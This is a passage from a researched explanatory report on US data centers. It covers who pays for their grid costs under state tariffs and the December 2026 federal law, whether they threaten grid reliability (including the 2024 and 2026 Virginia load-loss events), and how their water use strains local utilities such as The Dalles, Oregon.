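If 500,000 households covered the whole shortfall, each would pay $20 a year for a $10 million shortfall and $3 for a $1.5 million one. But a minimum payment is worth little if the customer is a company that a developer set up for a single project and the company goes bankrupt, so collateral matters most in that case.

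### Oregon's results

Oregon's POWER Act of 2025 requires a separate rate class for data centers of 20 MW or more, and contracts of at least ten years. In May 2026, the Oregon Public Utility Commission's *Order No. 26-154* (2026) applied the law to Portland General Electric, which serves much of the Portland area. The utility's data center customers must pay for at least 90% of the transmission and generation capacity in their contracts, and must pay the full cost of expanding the local distribution system to serve them.

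The new rates took effect on July 8. Data centers' rates rose by an average of 29% and households' fell by 1.3%, according to the Oregon Public Utility Commission's *PUC approves PGE rate updates resulting in higher bills for data centers*. A household that uses 780 kilowatt-hours a month saves $1.91. Other businesses also got small reductions.

Oregon offers the clearest evidence that a commission can move costs from households to data centers, because these are actual rates rather than a forecast. The amount moved is small, though, and comes from dividing existing costs differently. The minimum payments and exit fees won't really be tested until a large data center cancels or uses far less power than it reserved.

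Data centers still pay much less per kilowatt-hour than households. Before the change, they paid about 8 cents and households paid close to 20, according to a consumer group's figures in Samayoa (2026), *Portland General Electric’s data center customers to pay more for electricity*. A 29% increase raises the data center rate to a little over 10 cents. Some of the remaining gap is fair, because a large data center draws power steadily and makes little use of the neighborhood wires that households pay for.

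The parties in the case also disagreed over how long data centers should pay for growth. Portland General proposed charging the cost of new plants and lines to the customer classes whose peak demand was growing, but only for a period that would start at three years and lengthen to ten. The Oregon Citizens' Utility Board, which represents households, objected that power plants last much longer than that, so other customers would end up subsidizing data centers. An association of industrial customers warned that basing charges on growth at all was a major change and could harm existing customers.

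Amazon and the Data Center Coalition, the industry's main trade group, signed the agreement that set up the new rate class. The coalition opposed new surcharges, but the commission added a surcharge of 1 cent per kilowatt-hour for data centers of 100 MW or more. A data center drawing a steady 100 MW would pay $8.76 million a year. The surcharge revenue will go toward home repairs, energy efficiency and local energy projects. The commissioners wrote that very large customers impose real costs on others by using up scarce clean power and transmission across the region, but that these costs are "difficult to isolate".

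### Ohio, Virginia and Florida

AEP Ohio, which serves Columbus and other parts of the state, has had a data center tariff since July 2025. Dominion Energy's data center tariff in Virginia starts in January 2027.

| | Portland General Electric, Oregon | AEP Ohio | Dominion Energy, Virginia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size covered | 20 MW or more | 25 MW or more | 25 MW or more |
| Minimum payment | 90% of contracted transmission and generation | 60% to 85% of contracted capacity, depending on size | 85% of contracted transmission and distribution, 60% of generation |
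| Contract | At least 10 years | Up to 4 years of build-up, then 8 years | 14 years |

Under the formula in AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff*, the minimum share of its capacity that a data center must pay for rises with its size, up to 85%. A 50 MW data center must pay for at least 72.5%, and only those above about 117 MW reach 85%, the figure news reports often give as Ohio's minimum. The minimum is also lower during the first years, when a data center may start at half its contracted capacity.

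AEP Ohio is also protected against projects that never open. A customer that cancels, or delays by more than 12 months, before its planned connection date must repay everything the utility spent building for it, which would be the full $80 million in the substation example. Companies without strong credit and plenty of cash must also put up collateral worth half of their total minimum payments. A customer can end its contract early only after five years at full capacity, and must then pay another three years of minimum charges.

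The tariff seems to have discouraged speculative projects. Ohio's commission cited 30,000 MW of potential data center demand when it rejected challenges to the tariff, News From The States reported. AEP Ohio has said that requests fell by more than half once the tariff applied. The drop could help households well beyond Ohio, because the utility includes data centers with signed contracts in the forecasts it gives PJM for the capacity auction.

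Some other large customers also criticize the tariff. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association complains in *AEP Hits Record Earnings, Data Center Tariff Positions AEP for Even More* (2025) that neither the utility nor the commission published any analysis showing that the minimum payments were necessary. Its expert testified that the tariff could add billions of dollars to customers' costs. The association also pointed out that AEP itself credits contractual minimums with raising its revenue. That revenue helps households only if regulators count it when they next set rates.

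Florida's Public Service Commission approved large-load rates for Florida Power & Light in November 2025. Customers on these rates must sign a 20-year contract and pay for most of the power they reserve. Project Tango, a 600 MW campus, would have been large enough to fall under them, so Palm Beach County's households would have had some protection if the project had failed.

Lakeland's city-owned utility has to write its own terms, and Ohio's formula would protect residents from only part of the cost. If a 50 MW data center there used half its power, the formula's 72.5% minimum would cover about $3.6 million of the assumed $5 million annual cost of its equipment. Residents would pay the other $1.4 million, compared with $2.5 million without the minimum.

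### Costs that cross state lines

State commissions don't control the regional capacity price, so a data center in Ohio can make every minimum payment and still raise the price that New Jersey households pay. AEP Ohio's tariff has an especially narrow reach because the company delivers electricity that others generate.

PJM also spreads the cost of many large transmission projects among utilities in several states. In May 2026, the Maryland Office of People's Counsel (2026), which represents the state's households in utility cases, filed a complaint with the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). The office argues that PJM unfairly charges Marylanders for lines that they don't benefit from and that data centers made necessary. FERC regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power markets, so only it can order PJM to change the split.

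The amount of money at stake is unclear. An expert quoted in Inside Climate News' *FERC Order Bolsters Maryland Case Against Billions in Data Center Grid Costs* said PJM doesn't publish enough information to show the cost shift. PJM would have to identify the projects that data centers caused before FERC could assign more of those projects' cost to the areas where demand is growing. Each state would still have to decide how much of its share to charge data centers.

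In June, FERC ordered PJM and other grid operators to fix their rules for connecting large customers, but the orders stopped short of what the Trump administration wanted (Sorg and Paullin, 2026, *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*). Consumer advocates from five states complained that the PJM order didn't settle who pays for upgrades to the wider network (Howland, 2026, *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*). In October the Energy Department urged PJM to track which projects are late, smaller than planned or canceled, so that it could charge the cost of new power plants to the customers responsible (Howland, 2026, *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*).

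At a Heatmap event, Travis Kavulla of Base Power Company proposed a more thorough change. New customers would apply together during an "open season" and split the cost of expanding the grid, and existing customers would pay none of it.

### Confidential contracts

Some data centers buy power under individual contracts with utilities instead of a public tariff, and regulators often approve these contracts without making the price public. Eliza Martin and Ari Peskoe of Harvard Law School reviewed nearly 50 regulatory cases for *Extracting Profits from the Public* (2025) and argued that such contracts let utilities shift costs onto other customers. Utilities profit from building infrastructure, so they have a reason to attract data centers with low prices. They can then ask regulators to let them recover the difference from households, which can't switch to another utility. A discount of 1 cent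 per kilowatt-hour below cost on a steady 100 MW load would shift $8.76 million a year to other customers.

Martin and Peskoe make a good case that utilities have the motive and opportunity to shift data center costs onto households, but the secrecy they criticize also prevents anyone from calculating how much has been shifted. Virginia's legislative auditors, who did see detailed costs, found no subsidy in 2024. Utilities generally reply that regulators can see the full contracts and that publishing them would reveal customers' business plans. That is a better reason for withholding a company's construction schedule than for withholding whether its payments cover the cost of serving it.

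New tariffs won't end the dispute. Oregon's commission, for example, decided to use special contracts to reward data centers that can reduce their demand at busy times, because each site is different.

The Data Center Coalition told FERC that inconsistent state rules for connecting large customers create uncertainty and delay investment, according to ENR, a construction trade magazine. Utilities say they already protect households. In a statement in the White House's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* (2026), Indiana Michigan Power says of its approach to new customers that "growth should benefit everyone".

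### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House on March 4, 2026. They promised to build, buy or fund enough new generation to cover their data centers' demand and to pay for all the grid upgrades needed to connect them, according to Power Magazine's *Hyperscalers Sign White House Pledge to Fund Data Center Power, Grid Upgrades*. In July, 55 utilities, 106 energy cooperatives, 28 data center developers and 23 Republican governors joined them.

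The pledge isn't binding, as NOTUS's *Trump Expands His Ratepayer Pledge With Republican Governors, Utilities* points out. A household whose bill rises can't enforce it. Latitude Media, an energy news site, describes data center tariffs as essentially binding versions of the pledge. When Oklahoma Gas & Electric signed, its statement referred to a large-load tariff it had already proposed.

Even a company that keeps its promise may raise bills for a while. If its data center opens in 2028 and the power plant it paid for opens in 2031, it will compete with households for existing capacity for three years.

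### The federal law of December 2026

The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which President Trump signed on December 3, requires new AI data centers to cover added electricity costs, according to the Associated Press' *Trump signs permitting reform bill targeting energy costs and project delays* (2026). Most of the act concerns permits for energy projects. It passed the Senate 62-33 and the House 249-176.

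According to Edwards's *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (2026), the law directs federal regulators to make large data centers pay for their electricity and the grid upgrades they need. Utilities will have to report their sales to data centers separately, which should make costs shifted to other customers easier to find. They must also obtain financial guarantees before building for a data center, and a company that leaves may still owe its share of the costs, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Enacts Law Making Eligible Data Centers Responsible for Assigned Grid Costs* (2026).

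*Grid Funding from Data Centers in BAAJA* (Goggin, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) estimates that data centers could pay $55 billion in transmission costs under the law, $35 billion more than under existing policy. The bill's sponsors say this covers ten years. An extra $3.5 billion a year would save each of about 130 million American households about $2.25 a month, or less if businesses got part of the savings. A consulting firm produced the forecast with funding from the philanthropy Arnold Ventures, and the actual amount depends on rules that don't yet exist.

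EconoTimes also reports that utilities cannot charge households additional retail costs tied to data centers. That probably overstates the protection, because Goggin and colleagues describe the law's further ratepayer measures as policies states could choose to adopt. Charging data centers more for transmission also doesn't lower PJM's capacity price.

Senator Tim Kaine and people in Loudoun County, Virginia, worry that the law could speed up data center growth and raise utility costs (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Trump signs energy permitting overhaul into law*). FERC has until early March 2027, 90 days from the signing, to propose rules on how data centers will share grid costs.

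## Do data centers make the power supply less reliable?

Data centers have made the power supply riskier in PJM's region, but no public record appears to show that a household there lost power because of their demand. The "grid strain" that towns cite can mean too few power plants to meet peak demand, overloaded local lines and substations, or many data centers disconnecting from the grid at once, which has happened several times in Northern Virginia.

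### Power plants and peak demand

PJM's last two main auctions missed its target of no more than about one shortage in ten years. PJM had never before missed that target across its whole region.

| Delivery year | Capacity secured | Compared with the requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 2026/27 | 146,244 MW | Met, with no excess |
| 2027/28 | 145,777 MW | 6,623 MW short (4.3%) |
| 2028/29 | 149,182 MW | 6,831 MW short (4.4%) |

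Supply barely changed between the first two auctions, while the requirement rose by about 6 gigawatts. POWER Magazine's *PJM Widens Response to Data Center Load as Capacity Shortfalls Deepen* reports that PJM expects peak demand to grow by about 32 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030, and data centers to account for roughly 30 of those. Plant closures have also contributed to the shortfall, as owners have retired about 15 gigawatts of power plants in the region since 2022.

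A shortfall on this scale would not necessarily cause blackouts. PJM still expects to have 14.7% more capacity than its forecast peak demand in 2028/29, which leaves some room for breakdowns and unusually hot days, though less than it wants.

Much of the shortfall may also disappear before the delivery year starts. PJM planned to cover it with a special purchase of about 6,800 MW. Utilities then lowered their forecasts of data center demand, and analysts at the investment bank Jefferies said PJM might need as little as 630 MW (Howland, 2026, *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). PJM now hopes to begin the purchase in March 2027.

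Longer-range forecasts are more alarming and less certain. A study for Pennsylvania's utility regulator modeled a worst case for 2030 in which PJM would run short of power on more than 13 days a year, over 100 times its target rate (DiGangi 2026, *PJM faces 2030 reliability crisis if data center load growth continues*). On such a day, a grid operator would typically cut power to some customers in rotation for an hour or two.

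The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the US grid, is less worried about the near term. It saw no high-risk regions for the summer of 2026 (Larson, 2026, *Why a Calmer Summer Outlook Hasn’t Settled the Capacity Question*). Its winter assessment, published on November 18, found the grid better prepared than a year earlier. Parts of the Midwest, the Southeast and New England could still run short in extreme weather if gas pipelines or power lines reach their limits (Walton, 2026, *Fuel constraints could challenge grid this winter, despite resource improvements*). NERC expects demand to rise in 21 of the 23 regions it assessed, and names data centers as one of several causes.

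Aging power plants also make the power supply less reliable. The energy that coal and gas plants were unable to supply rose by 58.9 million megawatt-hours in 2025, according to NERC figures in DiGangi (2026), *Deployable reserves shrinking as coal, gas forced outage rates rise*. That increase averages about 6,700 MW over the year, as much as 67 data centers using 100 MW each.

### The summer of 2026

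Demand on PJM's grid would have reached 168,158 MW on July 2 if nobody had cut back, exceeding the 2006 record of 165,563 MW. Some generators broke down as demand approached its peak at around 5 p.m., and PJM called on customers who are paid in advance for agreeing to cut their use in an emergency. They cut about 6,100 MW that day and 5,000 MW the next, according to S&P Global. *Hot Weather Operations and Load Management Events, July 2-3* (Baker, 2026), PJM's review of the heat wave, reports that the system served the record demand reliably.

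Federal emergency orders also allowed PJM to call on backup generators at data centers and other large customers. In July, PJM warned twice that it might need them (PJM, 2026).

Data centers probably contributed to the emergency on July 2. PJM serves around 10,000 MW of large computing sites, so with the same power plants and no data centers, it might not have needed the 6,100 MW of cuts. But, as with capacity prices, some of those plants might have closed without the data center boom. More plants than usual also broke down.

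The customers who reduced their use had agreed to do so, unlike customers in a blackout. Most household outages start with a storm or a broken part on local wires, and utilities don't routinely report whether a nearby data center made one worse. So the lack of a known case is good evidence that data centers have not caused regional blackouts, but weaker evidence that they have never contributed to a local outage.

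### Local lines and substations

A region can have enough power plants and still lack the lines to carry their electricity to a particular city. Operators try to keep the load on each line low enough that if one fails, the others can take over its share. A large data center uses some of this spare capacity. Hot weather reduces it further, because air conditioners use more power and hot wires can safely carry less.

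PJM ran into such limits during a heat wave on May 18–20, 2026. PJM (2026) reported calling for paid reductions in electricity use of about 710 MW around Baltimore and Washington and in Dominion's territory, and 110 MW around Columbus, Ohio, to protect transmission lines. It also recalled equipment from maintenance, which owners often schedule for spring because demand is usually low then.

Data centers make up about 27% of Dominion's peak demand, so they very likely added to the pressure there. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how much smaller the cuts would have been without them.

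Substations can also fail for reasons unrelated to data centers. PJM said an equipment failure at a major substation before dawn on August 11, 2025, put as much as 1,200 MW at risk. Large data centers usually connect directly to transmission lines, so they seldom overload the wires on a residential street.

### How 1,500 MW vanished in July 2024

The sudden loss of a large customer can be as disruptive as the loss of a power plant, because generation must match demand from moment to moment. When demand drops, generators speed up and the grid's frequency rises above its normal 60 hertz. Voltage also rises because less power is flowing through the lines. If either goes too high, it can damage equipment or cause other machines to disconnect.

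NERC's *Incident Review* describes how this happened in Dominion's territory on July 10, 2024. At about 7 p.m., a lightning arrester, which protects a power line from surges, failed on a 230-kilovolt line and caused a short circuit. Circuit breakers shut off the line within 42 milliseconds.

Many short circuits, such as those caused by lightning or a branch touching a wire, are brief, so breakers automatically reconnect a line in case the problem has gone. The breakers at each end of this line were set to try three times. The arrester was still broken, so the attempts caused new short circuits, for a total of six in 82 seconds. Each time, the voltage nearby fell to between 25% and 40% of normal for up to 66 milliseconds.

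Data centers have batteries that take over during a dip like this, and most battery systems return the load to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers. But some of these sites had controls that counted the dips and, typically after three within a minute, moved the whole site to backup power until someone switched it back by hand.

The third dip came 16 seconds after the first. About 1,260 MW of data center load then left the grid and did not return for hours. The data centers' own controls, not the utility, disconnected all of the roughly 1,500 MW lost in total.

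Frequency rose to 60.047 hertz and took about four minutes to settle. Voltage reached 7% above normal, so operators switched off capacitor banks, devices that raise voltage. NERC did not consider either increase dangerous, but it worried that grid planners had long prepared for the sudden loss of a big power plant and not for losing this many customers at once.

### A larger event in July 2026

A similar event on February 17, 2025, also removed about 1,500 MW. At 7:56 a.m. on July 22, 2026, a wire came loose from its fitting on a 230-kilovolt line in Northern Virginia, apparently because badly tightened bolts had let the fitting overheat. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026, slides) gives a preliminary timeline.

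The breakers again worked properly and tried to reconnect the line. About 2,970 MW of data centers switched to backup power. Losing that much demand pushed up the voltage, which caused another 1,099 MW to disconnect about a minute later. PJM's total demand fell by nearly 4%, and demand in Dominion's territory fell by more than a fifth.

The grid's frequency reached 60.092 hertz. PJM, the grid operator, turned down power plants and brought the balance of supply and demand back within limits in nine minutes, when the rules allow 30. The data centers returned to grid power within half an hour. There were no significant reliability impacts on the grid, according to *PJM, Dominion Review Large Load Transfer Event*, an article on PJM's official news site, PJM Inside Lines.

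The second wave is the most worrying part of the July 2026 event, because it shows that one group of data centers disconnecting from the grid can cause others to disconnect. A similar event could be harder to handle on a mild night, when many generators already run near their minimum output and would have little room to cut back.

Data centers can also disturb the grid without disconnecting. During AI training, thousands of chips may calculate at the same time and then all pause to exchange data, so a site's power use can rise and fall within seconds. In its *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026), NERC reports that it has observed significant swings of this kind, which leave operators little or no time to react.

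### New rules for staying connected

NERC sent the power industry recommendations on large customers in September 2025. The replies showed that utilities and grid operators generally lacked adequate procedures, so on May 4, 2026, NERC issued its most serious type of alert, with seven "essential actions" on matters such as studies, monitoring and protection settings. Recipients had to answer 33 questions by August 3, but they face no penalty for not carrying out the actions, as the law firm Morgan Lewis explains in *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers From Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026).

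Regulators have begun writing binding rules. On July 16, six days before the larger Virginia event, FERC ordered NERC to submit enforceable standards by the end of 2026. NERC and PJM both sent FERC proposals in November, according to *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026). But NERC's first standards will not include "ride-through" requirements, which specify the dips a data center must tolerate without disconnecting. NERC expects to add those in 2027.

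Texas has had ride-through rules since August 1, 2026. PJM wants its own to take effect on January 16, 2027, for computing sites of 50 MW or more (PJM Inside Lines, *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability*, 2026). New sites would have to comply before connecting, and existing ones would have at least a year to do so. PJM believes the July 2026 event would have had smaller effects if data centers had followed these rules.

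Some existing sites may struggle to meet that deadline. In POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, Shalin Savalia, an electrical engineer at Amazon Web Services writing in a personal capacity, supports ride-through rules but warns that some equipment can't currently comply and that certain design changes take years. Savalia adds that switching to batteries costs a data center almost nothing, while losing power to its computers can be very expensive, so operators deliberately set its controls cautiously. Utilities could help by telling data centers how often nearby lines try to reconnect.

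This is probably the easiest part of the reliability problem to fix. The events came largely from uncoordinated control settings, and changing those is often much quicker than building a power plant.

### Do data centers distort the power in people's homes?

Household voltage should rise and fall in a smooth wave 60 times a second. Electronic equipment can draw current in short bursts, which distort the wave. Severe distortion can make motors run hot and shorten the life of appliances.

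In December 2024 Bloomberg News analyzed readings from hundreds of thousands of Whisker Labs' plug-in sensors for detecting electrical fire hazards. It found that more than three-quarters of the most distorted power readings came from within 50 miles of significant data center activity. Commonwealth Edison, the utility for Chicago and northern Illinois, strongly questioned the accuracy of the data and the assumptions behind it.

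The finding justifies investigation, but it doesn't show that data centers caused the distortion. A circle with a 50-mile radius covers about 7,850 square miles and can contain an entire metropolitan area, including factories, solar inverters and car chargers that can also distort power. A sensor at a wall outlet also picks up distortion from appliances in the same house. Nobody appears to have published a convincing test, which would take simultaneous readings at the data center's grid connection, at a substation and in homes, before and after the data center opened.

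### Would flexible data centers ease the strain?

Utilities build enough plants and lines to meet demand in the few hottest or coldest hours of the year, so much of that equipment has spare capacity the rest of the time. A data center that drew less power during those hours could run on the spare capacity without adding to peak demand.

In *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University studied 22 grid areas that cover most of the United States. They calculated how much constant new demand each area could take on without exceeding its past seasonal peaks, if the new customers cut back whenever demand got too high.

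| Share of yearly electricity use that new customers give up | New load the grid could absorb |
|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 gigawatts |
| 0.5% | 98 gigawatts |
| 1% | 126 gigawatts |

For a data center with a steady load, giving up 0.25% of a year's electricity is the same as shutting down completely for about 22 hours. In practice, the cuts would be partial and spread over more hours. The average cut would last 1.7 hours, and in nearly 90% of the affected hours the new customers could keep at least half their load.

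The estimate measures unused generating capacity but does not account for whether local lines could deliver the power. It also assumes that existing plants stay open and work when operators need them. In PJM, giving up 0.5% would make room for about 18 gigawatts, compared with the roughly 30 gigawatts of new data centers that PJM expects by 2030. Flexibility could therefore cover much of PJM's growth, but the region would probably still need new plants.

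Real-world tests have been much smaller. In Phoenix in 2025, the startup Emerald AI cut the power use of 256 AI chips by 25% for three hours while keeping their computing jobs within agreed limits. At roughly a kilowatt per chip, the reduction was well under a tenth of a megawatt. Google has also agreed with two utilities to reduce AI work when electricity demand is high.

The July 2026 disconnection showed, by accident and on a far larger scale, that data centers drawing thousands of megawatts could switch from the grid to their backup systems. Savalia argues that the same ability could help the grid if operators requested the switch and managed it gradually. But using backup generators more often would add to local air pollution.

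In August, PJM filed a plan to let new sites of 50 MW or more connect without bringing enough new capacity to cover their demand, on the condition that PJM could cut power to the uncovered part of their demand before calling on its existing emergency programs. FERC rejected most of the plan in October because it intruded on states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). In a separate case, FERC has allowed the Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, to offer large customers a less secure transmission service (Utility Dive, *Data Centers and the US Grid*).

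Texas has gone further. Its Senate Bill 6, passed in 2025, requires customers of 75 MW or more that connect after that year to have equipment that lets their utility cut their power when ERCOT orders blackouts to protect the grid. ERCOT can also require some of them to switch to backup power or use less electricity as an emergency develops.

If ERCOT had to cut 5,000 MW and data centers gave up 2,000 MW, other customers would lose only 3,000 MW. This would help protect households, but the disconnection requirement does not cover data centers that connected earlier. Operators would also need to disconnect the sites in stages to avoid a sudden swing like the one in Virginia.

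### What a town's moratorium changes

A town can do very little about a regional shortage of power plants. PJM serves 67 million people, and a 100 MW data center would add about 0.06% to its summer peak demand. If the town blocks the data center and the developer builds in another PJM town, the region needs just as much power.

A moratorium can make more difference to local lines, because keeping a large customer away leaves more capacity at the nearest substation. In a place with many data centers, such as Loudoun County, it could also limit how many sites react to the same voltage dip. But it doesn't affect data centers already operating, and a town's zoning powers don't normally cover their grid protection settings.

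A statewide pause has more influence where the grid operator serves only that state, as in New York. The operator there expects a power shortfall of 225 MW in 2033 and 1,850 MW by 2036 (Walton, 2026, *New York state is short electric resources beginning 2033*). Governor Hochul's pause on permits could affect that shortfall, but it ends by July 2027, so the rules that replace it will matter more.

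Lakeland also has more control than most cities because it owns its utility, which doesn't have to meet the demand of any large customer the city turns away.

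## Do data centers leave their neighbours short of water?

The four best-known complaints about data centers and neighbors' water, two in Georgia and one each in Indiana and Wisconsin, all concern construction. Nobody has shown that cooling left a neighbor without water in any of these cases. In the Indiana case, heavy groundwater pumping may well have helped cause nearby wells to fail. Cooling is a bigger problem for water utilities, because a large campus can need more water on a hot day than a small utility has to spare.

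### How much water a data center uses

The water that evaporates at a data center depends on two numbers:

water consumed = energy used by the computers × litres per kilowatt-hour

Computers drawing a steady 100 MW use 2.4 million kilowatt-hours a day. At 0.36 litres per kilowatt-hour, which is close to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's national average for 2023, they need 864,000 litres of water a day, or about 230,000 gallons. At 1.8 litres per kilowatt-hour, a reasonable figure for a site that relies on evaporation most of the year, they need about 1.1 million gallons a day.

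Real companies differ even more. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Small Bottle, Big Pipe*, collected 2024 figures for five hyperscale operators and seven colocation companies, which rent space to other firms. The hyperscale operators ranged from 0.10 to 1.36 litres per kilowatt-hour and the colocation companies from 0.06 to 1.28. The average for all twelve, weighted by energy use, was 0.57.

These figures are for consumption. Han and colleagues estimate that data centers evaporate about 75% of the water they withdraw, compared with about 12% for other customers of public water systems. A site that evaporates 1.1 million gallons a day needs a supply of about 1.5 million and sends the other 400,000 or so to the sewer. The utility has to build pipes and a treatment plant big enough for the full withdrawal, but consumption matters most for the river or aquifer.

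Power plants also evaporate water to generate a data center's electricity. Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid put this at 1.17 litres per kilowatt-hour for natural gas and 2.20 for coal, so a 100 MW load running on gas power would consume about 740,000 gallons a day at the plants. Most of that water isn't drinkable, and it may come from a river several counties away. Its use seldom affects the water supply of the town where the data center is.

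### The national total

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated in 2024 that American data centers consumed about 17 billion gallons of water on site in 2023, and that the power plants serving them consumed another 211 billion.

The company figures for 2024 suggest a somewhat higher on-site total. The five hyperscale operators account for about 86% of the hyperscale sector, and the seven colocation companies for about 22% of the colocation sector. Scaling up their water use to cover both sectors gives about 21 billion gallons consumed and 27 billion withdrawn. The estimate is rough because companies that publish their water use may be more careful with water than those that don't, and because it leaves out small server rooms.

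| Use in the United States | Billion gallons a year |
|---|---|
| Data centers, withdrawn on site (2024, scaled up) | 27 |
| Power plants serving data centers, consumed (2023) | 211 |
| New York City's water supply | 365 |
| Golf course irrigation (2020) | about 550 |
| Farm irrigation (2015) | about 43,000 |

Farms withdraw as much water in six hours as data centers do on site in a year, and golf courses use about 20 times as much as data centers. This comparison makes data centers look slightly better than it should, because nearly all their water is treated drinking water, while farms and many golf courses use untreated or recycled water.

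Data centers' share is likely to grow. Han and colleagues project that data centers will consume 60 to 110 billion gallons a year on site by 2030 if they use as much water per kilowatt-hour as in 2024. That would be 4% to 7% of all the water consumed by customers of public systems. If the industry cut its water use per kilowatt-hour by 10% every year, the total would be about half as large.

### The hottest day of the year

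A data center's yearly water use can hide the main problem for a utility, which has to build its treatment plants, pumps and pipes for the day of highest demand. Many data centers evaporate water only in hot weather, when other customers also use more.

A customer's "peaking factor" is the ratio of its highest daily water use to its daily average. Typical customers have a factor of 1.5 to 2.5, while data centers range from 3 to more than 30, according to *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026). A Microsoft facility in Wisconsin, for example, has a requested peak of 700,000 gallons a day but averages 23,000.

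If the 100 MW data center that averages 230,000 gallons of water a day used six times that on its peak day, which is a common ratio, it would need about 1.4 million gallons that day. Most smaller utilities can't spare that much, judging by the latest national survey of treatment plants.

| People served by the water system | Average spare capacity, gallons a day |
|---|---|
| 3,301–10,000 | 680,000 |
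| 10,001–50,000 | 840,000 |
| 50,001–100,000 | 2.5 million |
| 100,001–500,000 | 3.9 million |
| More than 500,000 | 9.4 million |

The survey dates from 2006, and an average is weak evidence about any one town. Han and colleagues argue that the situation is probably no better today, because utilities usually expand only as fast as the population they serve. In California, more than half of urban water suppliers reported in 2025 that they had no surplus over the year.

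Utilities have already run into these limits. In Newton County, Georgia, a data center developer asked for 6 million gallons a day, which might have used up the county's entire surplus. "We just don't have the water," a representative of the water authority said. According to county records in Virginia, expanding one project's supply from 2 million to 8 million gallons a day would limit the water available for other development nearby. A data center in Indiana may be unable to run at full capacity until 2031, when a new water supply is due to reach it.

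In such places, the usual result is a delay, an expensive upgrade or a data center that uses dry cooling. That may be why residents still have water even where a utility has little to spare. Residents may have to pay for the upgrade, though, if the developer doesn't. One technology company has promised up to $400 million for public water systems near its new campuses in Louisiana, but many towns have less bargaining power. Finding and developing a new water source can also take 20 years.

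Data centers nationwide could need 697 million to 1.45 billion gallons a day of new water capacity by 2030, according to the same projection, which assumes that water use per kilowatt-hour stays constant. New York City's supply averages about a billion gallons a day. The new capacity would be worth $7 billion to $58 billion, which is small compared with AI companies' spending but large for the local water systems that would have to build it.

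### Google in The Dalles, Oregon

The Dalles is a city of about 16,200 people in the dry country east of Portland. Google built its first data center there in 2006, and its share of the city's water has more than tripled since 2012.

| Year | Google's use | Share of the city's water |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | – | 12% |
| 2021 | 355 million gallons | 29% |
| 2024 | about 440 million gallons | about a third |
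| 2025 | nearly 550 million gallons | nearly 40% |

The 2025 figures come from OregonLive's *More Oregon water for Google's data centers, more concern over secrecy* (2026), which reported a 26% increase in one year. The 2021 figures come from WaterWatch's *Google's Water Use Soaring in the Dalles, Records Show*, and the 2012 share comes from The Corvallis Advocate's *As Google's Water Demands Grow, The Dalles Aims to Pull More*.

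Google's use in 2025 averaged 1.5 million gallons a day. That is about 0.004% of what the country's public water systems supply, but it is a lot for a city as small as The Dalles. The figures imply that everyone else in the city used about 870 million gallons in 2021 and 830 million in 2025, so Google accounted for essentially all the growth in the city's water use.

The Dalles stands on the Columbia River, one of the largest in North America, but the federal government controls that water and generally doesn't let new industrial customers take it. The city instead wants to enlarge a reservoir in the Mount Hood National Forest, which would require a transfer of federal land. In *As Google’s water demands grow, The Dalles aims to pull more* (2026), Oregon's public broadcaster, OPB, quoted Mayor Richard Mays as saying Google was "not a factor in this at all". But the city's water plan sets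 aside at least a million gallons a day for an unnamed industrial user. *The Dalles’ mayor called OPB’s data center story inaccurate* (Ehrlich, 2026) explains that city officials publicly criticized the reporting and that OPB stood by it.

Residents alone are unlikely to need the extra water, since the population has grown by only about 1,700 in 15 years. Daily Tidings' *Google Data Centers Used 40% of The Dalles’ Water* reports that the plan forecasts businesses will use an average of 5.7 million gallons a day by 2034, more than double the water consumed in 2024. The mayor may still be right that the city planned the expansion before it knew Google's needs.

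Google has paid for part of the supply it uses. It agreed to spend $29 million on the city's water storage and to transfer water rights to the city. *A new water infrastructure project is increasing water security in Oregon* (Townsend, 2025), a Google announcement, reports that the company and the city completed a system in October 2025 that stores water underground in the rainy season for use in drier months. Google said in an earlier profile of the site that the city would gain more than 100 million gallons a year beyond what the planned expansion needed.

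According to the same profile, the data centers consumed almost 275 million gallons in 2021, about as much as three large cherry farms. This is lower than the 355 million in the city's records because it excludes water returned to the city as wastewater. If both figures are correct, the site evaporated about 77% of the water it took.

No resident of The Dalles appears to have lost water because of Google. The risk is in a long drought, when the city would have to decide how much Google should cut back. One of the city's 2021 agreements guarantees Google a certain amount of water every year.

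### Muddy wells in Newton County, Georgia

Beverly and Jeff Morris live about 1,000 feet from a Meta data center east of Atlanta and get their water from a private well. Tan's New York Times article, *Their water taps ran dry when Meta built next door*, made their case famous. According to the article, their dishwasher, washing machine and toilet stopped working within months after construction began in 2018, and within a year their water pressure was down to a trickle. Jeff Morris eventually found that sediment had built up in the water.

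The Morrises and three other families have sued Meta and the public authority that manages the industrial park. They allege that clearing trees, blasting and digging disturbed the aquifer and sent silt into their wells, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia families sue Meta, accuse its data center of tainting their water* (2026). Their complaint about the wells is about the campus's construction and has little to do with cooling. The newspaper's reporter saw muddy water from the Morrises' filter, ranging in color from iced tea to used frying oil.

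Meta denies responsibility. A study it commissioned found that groundwater flows away from the families' properties, and the company says a local utility supplied all the water for construction and operation. The campus uses about 102,000 gallons a day, or 2% of the county's total, WSB-TV reported.

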